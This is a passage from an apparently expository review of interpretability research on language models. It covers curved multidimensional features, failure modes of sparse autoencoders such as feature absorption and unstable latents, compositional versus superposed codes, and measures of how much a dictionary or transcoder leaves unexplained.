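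They explain why one dimension would be a poor choice. If 150 counts lie along a line with enough space to tell neighbours apart, the largest activation must be far longer than the smallest. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, work badly with such a range, and they rescale activations between layers, which discards much of the information in the activations' length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up too much of the layer. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while giving their activations similar lengths.

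The curve also allows a comparison that a line doesn't. Suppose the network stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as plain numbers and multiplied them, which is roughly what attention can do with two one-dimensional values. With a width of 50 and a count of 45, the line is nearly full and the product is 2,250. With a width of 100 and a count of 30, there is plenty of room, but the product is 3,000. If the two values are instead angles on a circle, the network can rotate one of them by a fixed offset $\varepsilon$ and compute

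$$\cos\big(\alpha(i + \varepsilon - k)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle per character. This peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width just before the line is full. Several such heads with different offsets together estimate how much space is left.

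Interventions support the account. When the researchers deleted the six-dimensional subspace, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the part of the activation that represents the current count with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. This evidence is much stronger than a curve in a plot because it connects the shape to the weights that use it.

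### How dictionaries cut up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve because a dictionary had split it among ten latents, each of which responded to its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. About two were active at a time, and blending their directions reproduced the curve closely, with small kinks. The dictionary therefore describes the count correctly, but a researcher has to keep track of ten parts instead of one curve, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but finding it took much more work, and it would be hard to do for concepts that nobody can put on a scale in advance.

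Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" to mean a curved low-dimensional shape on which the activations for a concept lie. They distinguish two ways a dictionary could represent a manifold. It could span the manifold, using a small fixed group of latents that are active together for every value of the concept and act as coordinates, or tile it, using different latents for different stretches, like the ten latents for the character count.

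They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many latents it takes to rebuild each manifold. Reconstruction levelled off only at a number of latents well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. All five kinds produced something between spanning and tiling, in which many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches of the manifold, rather than a compact set of coordinates. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

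This is a problem for methods that inspect latents one at a time. A latent for one stretch of a curve can look like a separate feature, and pushing the activation along that latent's direction moves the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering models with single latents is often ineffective.

Engels and colleagues may have found only a few circles mainly because of how they searched. They grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on latents for colours, days and temperature, it failed to separate the three concepts. Latents for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions, and latents that span a subspace may be perpendicular. Grouping latents by when they are active worked much better. For example, latents that tile the same curve rarely fire together, and a statistical model can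 detect this. With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the evidence that such manifolds are everywhere comes mostly from concepts that researchers chose because they vary continuously.

### Values that no subspace carries

The circle and the character count both occupy small subspaces, so researchers can still list those subspaces. A value encoded in some other way would be harder to deal with.

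Suppose a layer stores two digits along a single direction, as the first plus a tenth of the second. The digits 3 and 7 become 3.7. Anyone who knows this encoding can read both digits exactly, but a linear readout explains only about 1% of the variance in the second. A sparse autoencoder with one latent along that direction would reconstruct the activations perfectly, so its loss would not show that the latent held two values.

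In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, not in a different direction. These are called "onion" representations because the token stored at the largest magnitude has to be decoded and removed before the next one can be read. Larger networks learned linear representations for the same task.

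We would need more evidence to generalise this result to language models. The networks that used the nonlinear code were tiny, and larger ones used a linear code. Codes that rely on a wide range of magnitudes also work poorly in transformers, for the same reason that a long line is a poor way to represent the character count. Still, the result disproves the claim that neural networks always store features linearly.

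*Interpreting Neural Networks Through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) raised a different problem with directions, which is that a direction may mean one thing at low strength and another at high strength. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network is a linear function. The patterns divide activation space into regions called polytopes. A direction has a constant effect within a region, but its effect can change at a boundary. For example, the output of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ stays at 0 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then increases as $x$ rises from 1 to 2. The staircase that Gupta and colleagues found is similar, since equal steps along the ring had very unequal effects.

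Polytopes would be awkward as a replacement for features, because a layer of 20 neurons can have about a million activation patterns. Black and colleagues also noted that a linear description may be valid in regions with few polytope boundaries. Their account is better read as a limit on how far a direction can be trusted than as evidence that features are not directions.

Searching for nonlinear codes with a probe or map flexible enough to find any of them won't settle the matter, because such a search finds structure even in a network with random weights. Different inputs to that network usually produce different activation vectors, so a flexible enough map can assign each vector any label, including the right day of the week. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under mild assumptions that unrestricted maps can match any network to any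 algorithm. Their maps passed intervention tests perfectly even on randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task.

A year earlier, Apollo Research had drawn the practical lesson that a search should be limited to structure the rest of the network could compute with. Restricting the search to directions is one way to do this. That restriction is probably too strict, but researchers who relax it have to explain why their new limit still reflects what the network can use.

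Limited searches have found little so far. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an openly available language model. Claflin then trained a second module to predict the autoencoder's remaining error from its latents, using both weighted sums of latents and products of pairs. The module reduced the error by about 23%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction, or about 1% of the original error. When Claflin trained the two together, the products contributed more: used alone, they gave 16.5% of the total improvement in the model's predictions. This is a single experiment by one researcher, and it would miss any code that is not a sum of products.

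### What is left of the hypothesis

Engels and colleagues separate two claims in the linear representation hypothesis. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the other is that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features. They reject only the first, and propose that

$$h = V_1x_1 + V_2x_2 + \dots + V_nx_n,$$

where each $x_i$ can now be a short list of numbers and each $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span the feature's subspace. The original formula is the special case in which every list has one entry.

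Olah took a similar position in his 2024 note *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, a reply to an early version of Engels and colleagues' work. He argued that a linear representation can have any number of dimensions, as long as the network combines features by adding them and expresses a feature's intensity by scaling it. The weekday ring qualifies because the network adds it to other features and a stronger activation enlarges it. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense. An onion representation is not linear, because scaling it changes which token it represents.

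This reply is reasonable, but many researchers did treat a feature as a single direction, including Templeton and colleagues when they introduced their method. Under the wider definition, finding a feature's direction no longer necessarily means finding the feature.

Superposition can still occur if features are subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues define a layer as being in superposition when the dimensions of its feature subspaces add up to more than $m$. The subspaces must then overlap, so removing one distorts the others. The safety argument still holds with "subspace" in place of "direction", but the list is harder to make because someone has to work out which latents belong together.

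The change weakens one piece of evidence for superposition. The ten latents for the character count outnumber the six dimensions they occupy, but they all describe one variable, so their number doesn't show that features overlap. If every feature were like this, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold 166 of them in perpendicular subspaces, and a dictionary would contain 1,660 latents although no features overlapped. Most latents are probably not of this kind, and a dictionary with millions of them is hard to explain this way. But counting features would require grouping the latents first, and Bhalla and colleagues call their own method for doing so a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

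## Are features independent atoms, or combinations of parts?

A dictionary can also contain more latents than the network has features because some latents stand for combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example credited to Smith. Suppose a network represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and its shape (circle, square or triangle). It needs only six directions, and each object activates two of them. A dictionary with six latents can learn these directions, but one with nine can instead learn a latent for each pairing, such as "blue square", and reconstruct the activations equally well with one active latent rather than two.

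A list of combinations is less useful than a list of parts because it doesn't show that blue squares and blue circles have a property in common. It is also longer, and the difference grows quickly. Four properties with ten possible values each give 40 parts but 10,000 combinations.

The list of combinations also works badly on new inputs. Suppose the training data contained no blue triangles, so the dictionary has only eight latents. Latents can't be negative, so any mixture of them that contains blue also contains some circle or square, and no mixture gives a blue triangle. The six parts can represent a blue triangle without any new latents. This matters for the safety argument because it has to cover such inputs too.

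### Composition competes with superposition

The network itself could also use either scheme. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how superposition relates to older ideas in neuroscience, discusses several ways to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, three of the options look like this:

| Code | Neurons needed | What represents a green square |
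|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | A neuron for green and a neuron for squares |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern over all four neurons |

People often call both the compositional and the dense code "distributed". Olah argues that the compositional code saves neurons through composition and the dense code through superposition, and that a network can have more of one only by giving up some of the other.

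The number of features a layer can represent depends on whether they can occur together. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. If only one feature is ever present at a time, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent $2^m$ features. Ten neurons can therefore represent ten features that combine freely, or 1,024 if only one is ever present at a time.

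Sparse features fall between these extremes. When most combinations are rare, their patterns go almost unused, and the network can use them for further features. In the note's example, the colours are in superposition with one another, and so are the shapes. Neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. This works because an object has only one colour and one shape.

The two strategies also generalise differently. In the compositional code, green squares and green circles activate the same "green" neuron, so anything a later layer learns about green from squares also applies to circles. In the dense code, the patterns for the two objects may have nothing in common, so the network has to learn about each object separately. A linear probe usually can't pick out "green" in the dense code either. Olah thinks it is misleading to credit distributed representations with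 both better generalisation and more features than neurons, because the better generalisation comes from composition and the extra features come from superposition.

Composition has costs of its own. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. In the local code this is easy, since each object has its own neuron. In the compositional code, the later neuron has weights $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ for black, white, circle and triangle, and it fires when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It needs

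$$b + c > \theta,\quad w + t > \theta,\quad b + t \le \theta,\quad w + c \le \theta.$$

Adding the first pair gives $b+c+w+t > 2\theta$, and adding the second gives $b+c+w+t \le 2\theta$, so no weights work. A network that needs many rules like this may benefit from representing some combinations separately. A latent for "blue square" may then describe the network faithfully, but the reconstruction loss can't show whether it does. Probing for colours can't show it either, because a linear probe can detect red in the local code by adding up the neurons for red objects.

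The compositional code is also ambiguous when there are two objects. A red circle next to a blue square activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a blue circle next to a red square, so even a complete list of colours and shapes would leave out which colour goes with which shape. A network could distinguish the two scenes by adding a vector that marks which properties belong to the same object. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn in *Relational Composition* that such vectors may work as references and carry no meaning of their own, so a dictionary could contain "features" that correspond to nothing in the input or output.

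### Why the sparsity penalty favours combinations

Olah thinks compositional codes are very good for interpretability because a short list of parts can describe a huge number of combinations. But sparse autoencoders may not find those parts even when the network uses them.

If the six directions in the network are all perpendicular and of length 1, the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions and has length $\sqrt2$. With two latents, one for each part, each has strength 1 and the total activity is 2. With a single latent that points along the sum, the total is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent reduces the sparsity penalty by 29%. This reduction doesn't depend on any link between colour and shape in the data, and the loss doesn't penalize a longer dictionary. Training a dictionary with a fixed number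 of active latents similarly favours combined latents, because each one leaves room for another latent.

A dictionary can also split a property that has no parts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One relevant property, whether the repeated name or the other name comes first, has only two values. Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from this task tended to learn many more than two latents for such properties, most without a clear interpretation. They reproduced this over-splitting in toy models.

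Variation among the activations for a single value is enough to make a dictionary split that value into several latents. Suppose these activations are spread evenly over a segment that runs from −1 to 1 at right angles to the feature direction, and the dictionary can use only one latent per input. A single latent pointing at the middle leaves an average squared error of about 1/3. Ten latents pointing at ten equal parts of the segment reduce it to about 1/300, even though the network has only one value to represent. Shi and colleagues also warn that a dictionary can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

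### How a general feature disappears into a specific one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a more harmful failure. It arises when one feature implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". Call the general feature the parent, with direction $W_1$, and the specific one the child, with direction $W_2$. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when it is present. Two latents describe them, using encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and dictionary directions $d_1, d_2$:

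$$e_1 = W_1 - \delta W_2,\quad e_2 = W_2,\quad d_1 = W_1,\quad d_2 = W_2 + \delta W_1.$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, each latent represents one feature. As $\delta$ rises, the child's latent includes more of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent weakens whenever the child is present. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the parent is present and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are. The child never occurs alone.

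| Present | Probability | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $W_1$ | 1 |
| Both | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)W_1 + W_2 + \delta W_1 = W_1+W_2$ | $2-\delta$ |
| Neither | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the expected activity is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

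which falls as $\delta$ rises. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the parent's latent is silent whenever the child is present. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Their construction lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, but requiring length 1 doesn't change the conclusion. The activity with both features present is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41.

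None of this involves superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular and don't interfere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a sparse autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. So sparse autoencoders, the method most researchers use to undo superposition, can fail even when there is none.

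The pattern also appears when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1 when the parent was alone. When the parent's strength varied across inputs, its latent fired weakly in some cases and not at all in others.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't activate on "short". A latent for that specific word activated instead. The word's latent had only a small component along the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly,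 so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

To see whether the model used this, they deleted the "short" latent on that word and measured how much the model's preference for S over other letters fell. It fell far more than when they deleted any other latent. Deleting the "short" latent had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would naturally be labelled "short".

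They found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They chose spelling as the test because the right answers are known, but it is a narrow test and doesn't show how often absorption affects concepts such as deception. The conditions that cause absorption are common, though, since most specific concepts imply general ones. A "deception" latent could miss certain kinds of deception that other latents cover, while its strongest examples all look correct.

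Not all splitting is harmful in this way. One of the Gemma dictionaries split "starts with L" into two latents, one for capital and one for lowercase letters. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and together they cover the general feature. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered over latents that nobody would think to check.

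### Do dictionaries agree on the units?

If networks are built from independent atoms and sparse autoencoders find them, different dictionaries for the same layer should contain the same atoms. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They tested completeness and atomicity on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

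"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. Reconstruction should improve if the added latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and get worse if it repeats information already there, which would then be counted twice. The cosine similarity between the latents' directions predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents with no match above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, while those with a closer match tended to worsen it unless they replaced the latents they matched.

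A dictionary of 1,536 latents contained 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", which nothing in the smaller dictionary represented. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features. But other latents in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

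Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A small language model, given only descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder's latents also closely resembled those of similarly sized dictionaries trained directly on the activations.

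The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is real, but the four parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Absorption would also produce the "capital E" part in Einstein's latent, which suggests that some of the composition comes from the sparsity penalty and not from the network.

Dictionaries of the same size agreed much better. Leask and colleagues compared two and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. If that result held generally, one could argue that each size gives a definite set of features, even if the set differs between sizes.

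It does not hold for every kind of dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% did. They repeated the measurement with other training methods.

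| How the dictionary limits activity | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the 64 largest latents | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| Penalises total activity | about 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the largest latents under several nested limits | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 3% |

Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, which may partly explain the high agreement they saw. The method whose dictionaries agree best with one another also reconstructs the activations worst, at least in this comparison. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

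Individual unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable as stable latents, to make up for their lower firing rate, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Still, the directions of the unstable latents in one run lay largely in the same subspace as those in other runs, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features were confined to a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even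 though the runs found the same plane.

This explains how a dictionary can recover the correct subspace even when its directions within that subspace are arbitrary. But in GPT-2 the shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for stable latents. Agreement on such a large subspace is a much weaker result than agreement on a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

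Stability is evidence that a latent reflects something in the activations, especially since most of it vanished in a GPT-2 with random weights. But stability doesn't show that the latent is an atom. In the absorption example, the loss favours the same wrong solution from every starting point, so a stable "starts with S" latent could miss "short" in all 96 runs.

### Nested dictionaries and levels of description

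One reply is that these are faults of particular training methods and can be fixed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has too few latents for specific concepts, so it has to learn general ones and keep them active on all the relevant inputs.

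The parent and child show why this works against absorption. Let the small dictionary contain only the parent's latent and the large one both latents, and add their reconstruction errors together. When both features are present, the small dictionary rebuilds $(1-\delta)W_1$, and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now costs something, and the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

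$$p_{11}(\delta^2 - \lambda\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best solution has $\delta = 0.05$ instead of 1.

A nested dictionary gets the parent's latent to fire in the right places, but with a slightly wrong direction, because the small dictionary can also reduce its error by mixing some of the child into the parent's direction. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, and the parent's latent has strength 1 whenever the parent is present. The best direction for the small dictionary alone is then $W_1 + 0.2\,W_2$. Mixing in the child increases the large dictionary's error, so the total error is lowest at about $W_1 + 0.11\,W_2$.

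Someone must also choose the dictionary sizes. A general concept is protected only if one of the smaller dictionaries includes it, and nothing guarantees that the chosen sizes match the levels at which the network organises its concepts. The nested method in the last row of Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison nests limits on the number of active latents, not dictionary sizes, so its better stability supports nested dictionaries only indirectly.

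Another fix is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. Pooling can't remove errors that occur in every run, such as absorption.

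Williams and colleagues also reply that there is no single correct level of description, so dictionaries of different sizes need not agree. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the size that best detected a known property with a single latent varied across datasets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Bhalla and colleagues likewise expect a concept that takes up more than one dimension to have several valid sets of directions.

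This is a good answer to splitting, since a list with "dog" and a list of breeds can both be correct. It is a weaker answer to the coloured shapes. A dictionary of combinations can't describe a blue triangle if it never saw one in training, but a dictionary of the six parts can, and a researcher can test which one predicts the network's behaviour on new combinations. The answer fails for absorption, because a "starts with S" latent that skips "short" is a wrong description of the first letter, rather than a coarser or finer one. Someone who relied on that latent to show that a model never uses a feature would miss some of the relevant cases.

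## If superposition were undone, what would remain unexplained?

Even if researchers fixed all these faults, so that every latent stood for one feature and every feature had a latent, they would still have to show that the list of features explains the network. Jake Mendel doubted that it would in his Apollo Research essay on the geometry of latents, and his main argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the dictionary.

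### A perfect list of 100 million features

Mendel begins with the idea that if you understand something, you can explain it to someone in concepts you both grasp, and the explanation is good if they can use it to build something that works the same way. An explanation of an activation space that relies only on superposition would go roughly like this. The space contains 100 million features, each with a short description. Every feature has a direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. It doesn't matter where the directions point, as long as they are nearly perpendicular. A more careful version adds the correlations between features and treats the rest of the arrangement as random.

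Mendel grants that the descriptions are accurate and that the dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly. He still thinks the copy would be less useful to a network than the original, because the original directions are not placed at random.

A small example shows what placement can do. Suppose the directions for "wolf", "fox" and "jackal" each contain a shared part $s$ and a part of their own:

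$$W_{\text{wolf}} = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,u_1,\qquad W_{\text{fox}} = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,u_2,\qquad W_{\text{jackal}} = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,u_3,$$

where $s$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A later neuron that reads along $s$ responds to all three with strength 0.6, even if it learned to do so from wolves and foxes alone. In a copy with random directions, a neuron that had learned to respond to wolves and foxes would barely respond to jackals. Both spaces contain the same three features with the same descriptions, but they generalise differently.

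A defender of the list can answer that $s$ is a feature too, and that adding "wild dog" to the list explains the overlap between the three directions. This works when someone can name the shared property, but it works less well for an ordering, such as the days of the week around a circle, because no single entry places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

One could also send the directions along with the descriptions. Mendel rejects this because the other person would receive a huge matrix that neither side understands. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, 100 million directions would take a trillion numbers to specify. Sending the network's weights would also let someone rebuild the space, but it wouldn't explain it.

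This is a good objection to treating the list of features as understanding, but a weaker one to using it for checks. A researcher can measure whether a deception feature is active without knowing why its direction points where it does. The direction's placement matters when the researcher has to predict how the network will treat an unfamiliar input, like the jackal.

Apart from the ordered circles, Mendel's evidence is that two-dimensional maps of latent directions show rich structure. He argues that if the descriptions captured everything, the maps should look like noise. But he also notes that text contains far more structure than a model uses, so a map may show patterns that the network ignores. Interventions like those on the character-count curve are better evidence, but researchers have done them for only a few concepts. There are also signs that networks respond to the shape of real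 activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), researchers passed a sphere of vectors through one block of a language model. When two natural activations lay on the sphere, the output stretched into two lobes, one for each. When the two activations were synthetic, the output had a single lobe. The experiment doesn't show which property of natural activations causes the difference.

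Mendel sees three ways to explain the missing structure. In the most pessimistic, each shape, such as a circle or a tetrahedron, has its own explanation, and no general theory covers them all.

Another is a theory that keeps the list and adds general rules for where the directions go. The closest example he could find was Anthropic's proposal to arrange features in a tree, linking each latent in a small dictionary to the finer latents that replace it in a larger one. He found it hard to see how a tree could explain a circle. The later account by Prieto and colleagues, in which correlations between features determine their placement, is a better candidate because it produces circles.

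Mendel gave substantial probability to the last possibility, that another theory will replace superposition. He imagines a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and sentences with similar meanings are close together. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats, so a clustering method would find "blue" and "boat". But these clusters are only a consequence of arranging sentences by meaning. Sparse autoencoders may find interpretable latents for a similar reason, even if the network doesn't compute with them. Mendel thought a replacement would become less likely as dictionaries improved, since any rival theory would have to explain their success. How much current dictionaries miss is therefore evidence about whether superposition will be replaced.

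### Three measures of what a dictionary misses

The usual measure of a dictionary is how much of the variance in the activations it explains. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of it with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

Explained variance weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, which can differ greatly from how much the network uses it. If 90% of the variance were in a component that later layers ignore, a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and none of the network's behaviour. Other common scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

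In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the path to a model's output they could follow. They used transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a block of neurons' output from its input. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. Replacing all the neurons with these latents gives a "replacement model" that can be run in place of the original.

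The replacement model makes errors, so for each prompt researchers add back whatever the latents missed at every layer and token. The corrected model then gives exactly the original model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are different for every prompt.

They then draw a graph of how tokens, active latents and corrections influence each other and the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there.

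To score a graph, they rescale the connections into each node so that their strengths add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The completeness score is the share of direct inputs that come from tokens or latents instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens. In one graph presented as representative, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so the other 39% of the influence began at error nodes.

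The replacement score is lower than completeness because gaps compound along a path. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, the share that can be traced back is $0.8^2 = 64\%$ after two steps and $0.8^4 = 41\%$ after four. This also explains why separate transcoders for each layer had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their paths are longer, averaging 3.7 steps in one example, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

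The simplest of the three measures is whether the replacement model, without corrections, predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude easy cases. For a small 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million latents, the three measures give very different results.

| Measure | What it counts | Share missed |
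|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The size of the error in the neurons' output, averaged over layers | about 11.5% |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output that begins at error nodes, in a representative graph | 39% |
| Next-token agreement | Prompts on which the replacement model predicts a different token | about 50% |

A model can be almost 90% explained by one measure and half explained by another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million latents.

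*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. The models and prompts differ from those in *Circuit Tracing*, so the scores are weak evidence about progress. The more useful result is that the errors were largest in the middle layers. On average, 27% of the variance was unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active latents, the share was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last of the 36 layers. Letting the transcoder move latents to the harder layers lowered the error there by less than two percentage points. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. If Qwen3-8B is typical, dictionaries are least accurate where researchers expect to find concepts such as deception.

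Errors also vary between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. They found this unsurprising, since the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data. But the safety argument is about unusual inputs like this one, and a dictionary's average performance on ordinary text doesn't show how it performs on them.

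### What the residual is made of

A residual doesn't by itself show that undoing superposition is insufficient, because superposition may not have been undone yet. The dictionary may be poorly fitted, with too few latents or an encoder that activates the wrong ones.

The activations may also contain dense structure, components that are active on every input. Suppose 100 dimensions of a layer carry independent values that are never zero, and the dictionary can use at most 60 latents per input. Sixty latents span at most 60 dimensions, so they will almost always fail to reconstruct the whole vector. A larger dictionary has more sets of 60 to choose from, which reduces the error slowly but never removes it.

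Part of the residual could also be a nonlinear function of the features, which a longer list of directions would not capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to tell these apart. They trained a linear map to predict the residual from the activation vector $h$. To see why this helps, suppose the dictionary misses one feature, with value $x$ and a direction $W$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the others. The residual then contains

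$$x\,W = (W\cdot h)\,W,$$

which is a linear function of $h$. A dense component that the dictionary misses also gives a linear residual. When an encoder wrongly switches a latent on or off, the error is generally not linear.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance across dictionaries for several models. It predicted less for larger dictionaries, as one would expect if they had learned some of the features that smaller dictionaries miss.

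Missing features and dense structure behave differently as the dictionary grows, because only the missing features can be learned. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained variance of a dictionary with $n$ latents, about 60 of them active at a time, with a curve of the form

$$U(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c.$$

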